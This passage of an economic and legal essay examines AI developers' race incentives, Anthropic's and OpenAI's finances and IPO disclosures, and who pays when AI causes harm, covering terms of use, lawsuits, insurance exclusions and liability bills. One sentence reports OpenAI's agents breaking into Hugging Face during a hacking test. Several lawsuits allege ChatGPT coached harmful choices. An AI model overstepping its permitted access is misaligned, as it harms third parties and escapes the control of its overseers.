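So Anthropic could pay for a year's delay even if every customer left. The calculation probably counts some computing twice, which makes the result look worse than it is. But Anthropic's costs rose by about two thirds between the second and third quarters and may keep rising. Anthropic would also have to avoid signing large new contracts.

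Anthropic's payments would be harder to cover the year after. If the remaining $826 billion fell due evenly over nine years, Anthropic would owe about $92 billion a year, excluding staff pay, which is more than a third above its current revenue. Much of the money is probably due earlier than an even schedule would imply, since the SpaceX payments run only into 2029.

It is uncertain how quickly Anthropic would lose customers if it fell behind. Many have no long-term contract and can stop paying at any time, and the five largest provide about a quarter of revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times. The third quarter of 2026 provides some evidence. In Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' that quarter, and it struggled against OpenAI. Its revenue still rose 47% on the previous quarter. Falling behind for three months reduced its growth somewhat, but falling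 behind for a full year could reduce it much more because customers would have time to switch.

The owners would lose more than the company's cash balance suggests. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and unvested shares. If investors want a return of 10% a year and a delay pushes every future profit back by a year, the company loses about 9% of its value, or $136 billion. If it waits alone and its rivals take a third of its business for good, the loss is $500 billion. With H at $100 trillion, as in the earlier example, these are the reductions in the probability of catastrophe that would make the year worthwhile:

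| | Cost to owners | Company counts all the harm | Company counts 1% of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits | $136 billion | 0.14 percentage points | 14 percentage points |
| Anthropic waits alone | $500 billion | 0.5 percentage points | 50 percentage points |

The figures for harm and lost business are invented, but the gap between the last two columns doesn't depend on them. A delay that is well worth its cost to the public can look far too expensive to a company that counts only its own losses. Anthropic's legal form allows it to use the first of those columns, and its founders have the votes to make it do so. They therefore couldn't cite a duty to shareholders as their reason for using the second.

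### What Anthropic told investors

The prospectus is the best evidence of which calculation Anthropic expects to make. The Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" in it, but Anthropic also says it can't assure investors that it will achieve that purpose. It tells them not to expect dividends in the foreseeable future. Investors who bought the shares would struggle to claim later that they weren't warned the company might put its purpose ahead of their returns, which makes caution legally safer.

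But the plan for recursive self-improvement and the refusal to slow down unilaterally gave investors reasons to expect rapid development. Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that new models could arrive faster than it can evaluate and safeguard them. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

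Mowshowitz thinks the document also understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Unless lawyers' caution explains this, Anthropic expected investors to dislike a more candid version, which is a sign of market pressure.

On the day of the listing, Amodei said that the company's stronger finances "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", according to Hindustan Times. The cash calculation gives him some support, because a company with $237 billion can refuse more than one that needs to raise money next month. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that he also told CNBC that AI that helps to build AI was like a car that could suddenly go at 200 miles an hour instead of 60, and that Anthropic might choose to drive at 90. That is far below the maximum but still 50% faster than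 before. WPXI adds that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Employees now see every trading day how such choices affect their savings. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares immediately. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the founders must wait up to a year. Until May 2027, many of the people whose support the founders would need in any dispute with the trust will therefore have a reason to dislike announcements that lower the share price.

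### OpenAI's position

OpenAI has less financial room. In September 2025 The Information reported that the company expected to burn $115 billion of cash by the end of 2029. Its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10.9 billion, and at that rate it would lose more than $115 billion in under three years. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because operating losses include some non-cash costs, such as shares given to staff. OpenAI's cash of more than $130 billion would cover about three years of losses at that rate, but not the growth in its computing bills.

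OpenAI has also found money harder to raise. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September OpenAI sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by December it had cut this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors were less interested than it had hoped, and that it expected to list in the first half of 2027. Greg Brockman, its president, describes the timing as OpenAI's own choice. *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* (Ryan, 2026) reports that he told a conference the company would list "when we feel is the right time for us", and that he had never felt more confident.

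Both accounts can be partly true. But a company that has just lowered its price has a strong reason to show growth before it goes public, and it grows by releasing new models. Brockman says OpenAI had a difficult first half of 2026 because it initially struggled to win customers for AI that writes software, a market where Anthropic had become prominent. The directors are free to ignore shareholders on safety, but investors can still refuse to buy the next round of shares.

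### Could a company that cared less about profit restrain the others?

Some critics conclude that investors and computing suppliers have so much leverage that only profit-maximising companies can stay at the frontier. Anthropic's accounts don't support a claim that strong, at least for a year or so. A more careful argument is about what a developer could achieve even if its backers didn't mind losing money.

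*Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, a paper in *Management Science*, models a socially minded AGI developer. Its assumptions are generous: the risks of AGI are real, safe AGI products are possible, and some funders will pay for them at the expense of profit. In the model, for-profit firms can also release unrestricted products that may do harm. The paper concludes that the socially minded developer still can't minimise that harm.

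Once a for-profit firm has built its product, it can't recover the development cost by stopping, so it will keep selling at any price above the cost of serving a customer. Suppose customers would pay $100 a year more for an unrestricted product than for a safe one, and serving them costs almost nothing. If the for-profit firm cuts its price nearly to zero, the safe developer would have to give its product away and pay each customer about $100 a year to compete. With a billion customers, that would be $100 billion a year. The for-profit firm can foresee that no funder will keep this up, so the threat of safe competition doesn't stop it from building the unrestricted product.

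This is a problem for the common defence that a responsible company has to be at the frontier so that less responsible ones don't dominate it. A responsible company can make its own products safer and win some customers, but in this model it can't afford to displace its rivals. The argument assumes that customers don't prefer the safe product. If they did, as a bank worried about accidents might, the subsidy would shrink or disappear. The argument is also only about competition between products, so it doesn't rule out helping in other ways, such as sharing safety research or persuading governments to set binding rules for every company.

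### A duty, a temptation or a condition of staying in

Removing the legal duty to shareholders would probably change little. OpenAI built ChatGPT without such a duty, its directors must already ignore profit when they decide about safety, and Zuckerberg largely runs Meta as he chooses despite the duty. Removing it would matter for an ordinary corporation whose board wanted to give up a profitable system purely to protect outsiders, but no developer is known to have tried that.

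Removing the prospect of wealth might change behavior more than removing pressure from shareholders. Google's record and the staff revolt at OpenAI are both consistent with people choosing the profitable course when no shareholder could force them to. But people in both cases may also have acted out of ambition or loyalty, so it is plausible but unproven that profit tempted them.

Anthropic and OpenAI also increasingly need profit to stay in the field, because they must grow or raise more money to honour their contracts. Their executives signed those contracts, so they partly chose this constraint, and it binds over several years rather than month to month. It can't explain the whole race, because Alphabet and Meta are racing too, even though they could fund a much slower programme from their advertising profits.

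## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

In the rule for going ahead, the legal part of s is what a developer expects to pay for harm, which depends on whether injured people can get money from the developer. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that customers, courts and regulators all push companies to make safe products, but that this pressure appeared weaker in AI than in other industries. All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation.

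A claim for damages can fail at several points before the developer has to pay anything. Developers created some of these obstacles, and others come from laws older than the companies.

### What users agree to

Anyone who uses ChatGPT for personal purposes in the United States accepts OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). OpenAI provides the service "as is", and users agree to rely on its output at their "sole risk". The terms cap OpenAI's total liability to a user at the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Under these terms, a user who lost $50,000 because of bad tax advice from ChatGPT could recover at most $100 if they used the free version, or $240 if they had paid $20 a month for the past year.

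Users also agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury, and not to join a class action, in which many people with the same complaint sue together. They can opt out of arbitration by filling in a form within 30 days of opening an account.

Businesses that accept these terms also have to indemnify OpenAI, which means covering its losses and legal fees if their use of the service leads a third party to sue. If a clinic used ChatGPT to advise patients and an injured patient sued OpenAI, the clinic could have to pay for OpenAI's defence.

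OpenAI also indemnifies enterprise customers against claims that ChatGPT's output infringes someone else's intellectual property. Large customers probably get this protection because they can refuse to buy without it, while a stranger who might be hurt by the system has no such bargaining power.

These terms are the plainest example of a developer deliberately shifting losses to others, but they apply only as far as the law permits. California law, which governs them, doesn't let a company contract out of responsibility for fraud or deliberate injury. The terms also bind only the people who agreed to them. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians as well as drivers. Like those pedestrians, the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would not have agreed to any terms.

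The terms can still help OpenAI in court as evidence that it warned people. *The Warning Label*, by scenarica, reports that when a family sued over medical advice, a spokesperson pointed out that under the terms, users should not rely on ChatGPT as their only source of medical guidance.

### Carelessness and cause

The most familiar claim for an injured person is negligence, which requires showing that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Courts have not settled what reasonable care means in training or releasing an AI model, so some plaintiffs look for a safeguard that the developer already had and didn't use.

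The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, allege that ChatGPT planned how she could stop taking her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that they cite OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. The rulebook makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a rule that users can't override, but gives less authority to the guidance against regulated medical advice. Matt and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, make a similar comparison. They say OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

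If the families are right about the facts, the comparison is good evidence that a stronger safeguard was possible, though it doesn't prove that the safeguard would have saved either person. OpenAI called the Wan case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued. In the Raine case, it denied responsibility and blamed the death at least partly on Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

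Causation is even harder to prove when another person commits a crime. Victims' families and survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing OpenAI because the accused gunman had used ChatGPT. OpenAI's defence, an ordinary one that long predates AI, is that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation will be the central issue in negligence claims over chatbots and that the outcomes will depend heavily on the facts of each case.

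The families in these cases have chat logs, but a laboratory accident or a cyberattack might leave no record that a particular model helped, and statistics wouldn't necessarily be enough to prove it in court. Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year, and a new model raises the number to 150. A third of the attacks now happen because of the model, but nobody can tell which ones. Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, and for each victim the chance is only one in three. All 150 victims could therefore lose their cases, and the developer would pay nothing for the 50 extra attacks.

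It is in some ways easier to hold a developer liable when its AI system acts on its own. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. No criminal or careless customer was involved. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Iowa is suing OpenAI partly over how it tests autonomous agents. The defence that somebody else committed the crime will be less useful to developers as their systems do more without human direction.

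### Whether a chatbot is a product

People injured by a defective product can often sue under strict liability, which makes the manufacturer pay even if it was careful. They still have to prove that a defect caused the injury. But American courts have usually treated software as a service rather than a product, so injured chatbot users would have to sue for negligence and prove that the company was careless.

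*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of liability for harm caused by an AI system. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

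That distinction helps people who blame a chatbot for pretending to be human or for encouraging dependence. It may not help the victims of someone who got accurate instructions from a chatbot, because a court could treat the instructions as ideas. OpenAI makes a similar argument in the Florida shooting cases, where it denies that a chatbot can be liable for the criminal use of factual information and also denies that ChatGPT is a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs have since amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

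Judge Conway also allowed a claim against Google. Garcia alleged that Google had built the app's underlying model and helped integrate it, and the judge accepted that this could make Google a component part manufacturer, as the law professor Goldman explains in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. So if a developer sells other firms access to its model, someone hurt by one of their apps might be able to sue the developer.

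Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words as free speech. The judge rejected that defence at an early stage of the case, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025). Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, and no appeal court reviewed it.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act could also stop a claim. Congress passed it in 1996 to protect websites from liability for what other people post on them. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a California judge used it to dismiss a suit against Google over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps that other people had made and Google carried in its store, though the plaintiffs can amend their complaint. The protection fits a chatbot's answers poorly because they come from the company's own model, although a developer might have a better case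 when its chatbot merely quotes a website.

Even social media companies, which publish other people's posts, can lose lawsuits over their own conduct. In March 2026, verdicts in New Mexico and California state courts held prominent platforms liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes *Garcia* as extending the same design-focused reasoning to chatbots.

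### Losses nobody sues over

If a faulty AI assistant costs ten million people $30 each, the total loss is $300 million, but hardly anyone will spend days in arbitration to recover $30. Class actions exist for this situation, but OpenAI's terms bar them for users who haven't opted out.

Other losses, however large, give no one a legal claim. A translator who loses her livelihood because customers switch to AI usually can't sue the developer, since the law treats losing business to a competitor as part of ordinary commerce. The same would apply if AGI replaced most office workers.

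State governments can avoid some of these obstacles because they never accepted the terms of use. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix say the main accusation in the October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. A state that sues over misleading claims doesn't have to show that the chatbot caused a particular death. The eight states also complain about small or scattered harms, such as poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking, which few individuals would take to court.

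Oregon followed on 17 November and asked for at least $2.035 billion, a figure based on the number of children in the state who use ChatGPT or have access to it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). That is less than 2% of OpenAI's cash, but Oregon has only about 1.25% of the American population. If every state won the same amount per resident, OpenAI would owe about $160 billion, more than all its cash. No court has yet tested Oregon's demand, but it shows that small losses spread across many people can become a serious cost once somebody has the power to sue for the total.

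### Harm too large to pay for

Even if the injured people overcome all these obstacles and win, the developer may be judgment-proof, meaning that its assets and insurance can't cover the damages. The economist Steven Shavell argued in a 1986 paper, "The Judgment Proof Problem", that someone who can't pay for all the harm they might do has too little reason to prevent it.

Suppose a developer can pay at most $500 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is $100 billion, but the developer expects to pay only 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. The public bears the other $95 billion. Even with perfect courts and no liability caps, the legal part of s in the rule for going ahead is therefore 5%. In the earlier example, a developer went ahead once s dropped below 40%.

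The shortfall also affects which precautions are worth buying. A safeguard that halves the chance of the accident to 0.5% would save society an expected $50 billion, but under strict liability it would save the developer only $2.5 billion. Under negligence, a developer that takes the care a court would require owes nothing even if the accident happens, so it would avoid the whole $5 billion in expected liability.

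| Cost of the safeguard | Worth buying for society | Developer buys it under strict liability | Developer buys it under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $4 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| $20 billion | Yes | No | No |

The developer would buy the $20 billion safeguard only if it had at least $4 trillion to lose under strict liability, or $2 trillion under negligence. So strict liability can do less than negligence to make a company careful when the possible harm is far greater than its assets. Negligence has this advantage only if a court can tell which safeguards a careful developer would have used, which is doubtful for a technology with no settled standard of care.

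Anthropic has roughly $237 billion to draw on and OpenAI roughly $130 billion, so assuming that either could pay $500 billion is generous. Their market values are much higher, but mostly reflect expected future profit, and much of that value would disappear after a catastrophe. If either company went bankrupt, victims might also have to share what was left with its suppliers.

Shareholders generally lose only what they invested, so victims couldn't easily collect from them any damages the company can't pay. Even so, the heirs in a murder-suicide case sued some of OpenAI's investors, along with the company, Altman and several employees. In April 2026 a federal judge let the suit continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). He ruled only that a similar case in a state court didn't prevent this one from going ahead, and didn't decide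 whether an investor can be liable.

No court could award damages after human extinction, because no one would be left to sue or be compensated. The legal part of s is therefore zero for that harm, whatever the law provides. Only conscience and its leaders' wish to stay alive could restrain a developer.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance can reduce Shavell's problem if the insurer checks how careful each company is and charges careless ones more. But a developer has little reason to buy enough. Full cover against the accident in the example would cost at least $100 billion, the expected loss, and would save the developer only the $5 billion it would expect to pay without insurance.

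Insurers are also becoming less willing to sell cover for AI. The Insurance Services Office, part of the analytics company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that insurers around the world use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, from a company's general liability policy. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the definition of generative AI covers any system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and computer code, and this includes almost every product of the leading developers.

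By July insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The law firm Fenwick compares this to the history of cyber risk. Ordinary policies at first covered hacking without mentioning it. Insurers then excluded it and eventually sold separate cyber policies. AI may follow the same path, but a policy for chatbot errors wouldn't necessarily cover a catastrophe. International Business Times reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of a catastrophic incident that would be uninsurable.

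Because of the exclusions, a rich company has to pay for more of the harm itself, which gives it a stronger reason to be careful. But a small business that uses AI may go bankrupt, leaving its victims unpaid.

### Where liability reaches developers

*Garcia* led to a settlement without a verdict. The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the two companies told several courts they were finalising settlements in five cases, including Garcia's. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that Judge Conway dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen the case. A settlement compensates the family and may make a company more careful, but the next family still has to argue the same legal points from the beginning.

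Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability (*Raine v. OpenAI*). In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve suits against the company and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raines' case among them. A shared question in the cases is whether GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was a defective product. Lawyers filed more suits in October and expect them to join the group. By the end of November, no ruling had been reported on whether OpenAI is liable for Adam's death.

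Copyright owners have done much better so far. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement covers about 480,000 books and pays roughly $3,000 for each. The judge had already ruled that training AI on lawfully acquired books was legal, so Anthropic was paying only for the piracy.

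The authors had two advantages over most injured people. They could identify exactly which books Anthropic had taken, and American copyright law sets damages for each work, so they didn't have to prove how much money they had lost. The maximum for deliberate infringement is $150,000 per work, or $72 billion for 480,000 books, far more than Anthropic could then have paid. A company facing such a large sum has a strong reason to settle even if it thinks it might win.

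Website owners are trying to hold AI developers liable through contracts. Reddit claims that Anthropic broke Reddit's user agreement by collecting users' posts to train its model Claude. According to National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026), a judge let most of the claims go ahead in September 2026 but hasn't decided whether Anthropic is liable.

The European Union has gone further than American courts in settling what counts as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. Courts can also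 order companies to disclose evidence, and companies can't exclude this liability in their terms of use.

The directive removes several obstacles but leaves others. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses such as the cost of bad tax advice. A developer can generally defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time was too limited to reveal the defect, which could be a strong defence for a system that nobody fully understands. The directive also doesn't require developers to hold enough money or insurance to pay for the harm they cause, so Shavell's problem remains.

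In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with some of the other claims. It would have made it easier to prove fault and causation when AI did harm, for example when a recruitment system discriminated against an applicant. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Those claims still depend on the different laws of the member states.

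### Shifting a loss and leaving it

One way to distinguish deliberate shifting of liability from a gap in the law is to ask whether the developer could end the arrangement by itself. OpenAI could delete the $100 cap, the class action waiver and the indemnity from its terms, but it can't change the proof of causation that courts require or the rule that shareholders aren't responsible for a company's debts.

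OpenAI didn't create the uncertainty about whether software is a product, but it is asking a court to settle the question in its own favour. Any defendant would do the same, and the argument may be right. A developer that also lobbies to preserve a gap in liability bears more responsibility for the losses that go uncompensated as a result.

Developers didn't create Shavell's problem either, but they can choose whether to take advantage of it. Similarly, a driver who can afford only minimal insurance didn't write the bankruptcy laws, but he still decides whether to drive a tanker full of petrol through a town.

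The contract terms mostly shift modest losses to users and customers. The largest losses would fall on people outside those contracts, because there are limits to what any company can pay and any court can do. Even if OpenAI and its competitors removed every liability cap from their contracts, the developer in Shavell's example would still expect to pay only $5 billion of the $100 billion.

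## Whether limited liability speeds up development

Leaving most of the cost of a catastrophe to others helps to drive the race only if developers would go more slowly, or take more care, if they had to pay in full. No country has yet made AI companies pay for a catastrophe, so the evidence on how they would respond is indirect.

### What companies ask lawmakers for

If developers expect liability to cost them a lot, they will probably lobby against it. They had an early opportunity with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Under the bill, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and let the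 state's attorney general sue.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its author, arguing that the federal government should handle national security risks and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. The letter doesn't mention liability, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI feared liability. Meta was more direct, complaining of "disproportionate obligations on model developers", who might be held responsible for what other people did with their models, Government Technology reports. Meta was then giving away its Llama models for anyone to adapt, so it had little control over their use. It also objected to a mandate to meet "standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

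In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wanted stronger liability and weaker regulation. It told a committee chair that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if flaws in its safety plan had materially contributed, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train its system to refuse to help. In return, the company wanted to remove most of the state's power to act before anyone was hurt.

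That is a poor trade for the largest harms. In a 1984 paper comparing liability with regulation, Shavell argued that liability works well when companies understand the risks better than regulators do, and regulation works well when companies couldn't pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit. Anthropic relied on the first point, but the second would also apply to an AI catastrophe.

Lawmakers adopted many of the amendments. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain of this. It counted clearer liability among the benefits. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Anthropic later endorsed the bill's successor, SB 53, which relies on disclosure.

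OpenAI's clearest move on liability was to back SB 3444 in Illinois, as Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. The bill would limit developers' liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. Cutinello, covering a hearing for The Daily Line, calls it "an initiative of OpenAI". According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, a developer would not be liable if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and "did not intentionally or recklessly cause" the harm. A developer could also meet the publication conditions by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements.

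So a developer whose carelessness caused $900 million of property damage might have to pay all of it, but if the damage came to $1.1 billion, the developer would owe nothing unless it had been reckless. Above the threshold, the shield would save the developer more as the damage grew, up to the most it could have paid. A company with $500 billion would save $300 billion in a $300 billion accident, but no more than $500 billion in a $10 trillion catastrophe.

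OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low", because the law usually makes companies pay for harm from highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", although the bill would have protected Anthropic too. It backed SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic risked fairly little by supporting stricter rules. It allows only adults to use Claude, so liability for harm to children would probably cost it less than it would cost OpenAI, and experts already expected SB 3444 to fail. The Senate sent that bill back to the Assignments committee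 on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*). In July Governor JB Pritzker signed a different safety law, modelled partly on those of California and New York (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

Other bills would extend liability by letting people sue AI developers much as they sue manufacturers. These include Illinois's *SB3502* and the federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. A developer's public support for either bill would be better evidence that it accepts liability than support for a disclosure law.

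Companies could also escape state liability through federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. Amodei publicly opposed it, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. OpenAI has long preferred national rules, and told Munis it hoped state laws would "inform a national framework". It may simply want to avoid the expense of following fifty sets of rules, rather than to limit its liability. A national law would lower s in the rule for going ahead only if it also blocked ordinary claims for negligence and defective products.

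The Illinois bill is good evidence that OpenAI would rather not be liable for catastrophes, but weak evidence that liability would slow it down. The bill's liability shield would have required little of OpenAI, which already had a published safety framework. Any company will accept protection from lawsuits on those terms, even if it expects the lawsuits to change nothing.

### How much delay liability could buy

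Suppose a developer can pay at most $500 billion, and a year's delay would cut the chance of a catastrophe that does more damage than that by one percentage point. Even with perfect courts, waiting would save the developer only $5 billion in expected damages. By the earlier estimate, a year's delay would cost Anthropic's owners $136 billion if everyone waited and $500 billion if Anthropic waited alone, so $5 billion would cover about two weeks of delay in the first case and less than four days in the second. Even if liability would take the whole $1.5 trillion company from owners who would otherwise keep it, they would accept less than six weeks of delay if everyone waited.

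But the same developer would spend $2 billion on a safeguard that reduced the risk just as much. Liability should therefore affect how a company tests its models and which customers it accepts much more readily than when it builds AGI. It should also do more to prevent harms the company can afford to pay for. If releasing a model this month would cause $20 billion of damage that another month's work would prevent, a developer that had to pay would have a strong reason to wait.

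### Medical devices, reactors and vaccines

Critics of liability often say that it discourages innovation, which implies that limiting it speeds innovation up. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have tested this on medical devices and found evidence both for and against it.

"Tort Reform and Innovation" (2017) compared American states that capped malpractice damages with states that didn't. Medical device patents fell by about 14% after the caps, mostly among inventors in the states that had passed them. The decline was largest in fields where patients sue most often. This is probably because doctors who fear lawsuits want safer equipment, and caps weaken that demand.

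Their study of implants found the opposite. Around 1990, after a manufacturer of faulty jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a small amount of material for them. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Patents for implants fell by about a third relative to patents for other devices, while suppliers' own innovation in the materials hardly changed.

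Both results depend on who is liable. The caps protected doctors, who use devices, so the closest parallel is a hospital or bank that uses AI. It would demand safer models if it had to pay for mistakes. DuPont could leave the implant business because it earned almost nothing from implants. OpenAI and Anthropic can't leave AI in the same way, but they could refuse to supply a small medical company whose product might bring expensive lawsuits. Liability might then slow useful applications more than the race to AGI. Patent counts are also a poor measure of that race because they don't show how dangerous each invention is.

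Nuclear power is the best example of a liability limit that helped an industry grow. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for a nuclear accident, after companies said they wouldn't build reactors without a cap. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978 and accepted a finding that the plants in the case would probably not be completed without it. Yet American utilities stopped ordering new reactors around the same time, so the cap wasn't enough to keep the industry growing when other conditions worsened.

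AI companies, by contrast, have spent hundreds of billions of dollars without any such cap, which suggests that they don't need one to go ahead. They may think a catastrophe is unlikely, or be counting on a bankrupt company being unable to pay. The nuclear cap also came with obligations. Reactors need a licence, each must carry $500 million of insurance, and if an accident's damages exceed that, every operator has to contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Operators therefore have a reason to care about one another's safety. SB 3444 would have given AI developers protection from liability in exchange for documents.

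Vaccine makers also obtained protection from liability. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund that compensates injured people without proof of fault. The fund is now financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. In a 2004 study, the economist Amy Finkelstein looked at three policies that made vaccines more profitable, including the fund. She found that companies started about 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines for the diseases those policies covered.

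Protection from liability can increase development, at least when profits are small and lawsuits are a large part of the cost. Those conditions held for childhood vaccines in the 1980s, but they don't hold for AGI, from which investors expect enormous profits. Vaccines also protect people who never buy them, which gives the public a reason to share the cost of injuries. Developers could claim something similar for an AI that cures diseases, but the vaccine injury fund pays for a small number of known injuries from products that regulators have already approved.

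### A catastrophe that cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses a mathematical model to link liability to the race. In the model, the size of a catastrophe doesn't affect when competitors deploy AGI unless one of them would suffer an extra loss for causing it.

Two identical competitors can each deploy AGI. Deploying costs I. With probability π the system is safe and whoever deployed it first wins a prize V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each competitor D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

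Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The follower wins nothing but suffers the same catastrophe. A competitor prefers to lead if the leader's payoff is larger. Since (1 − π)D is subtracted from both payoffs, it drops out of the comparison, leaving

πV > I

Suppose π is 0.9, I is $0.5 trillion and D is $100 trillion. Each competitor deploys once AGI is worth $0.56 trillion. The leader would break even only at $11.7 trillion if it counted its own losses from a catastrophe, and the two competitors together would break even only at $22.8 trillion. Between $0.56 trillion and $11.7 trillion, a competitor deploys even though it expects a net loss, because letting the other go first would be worse.

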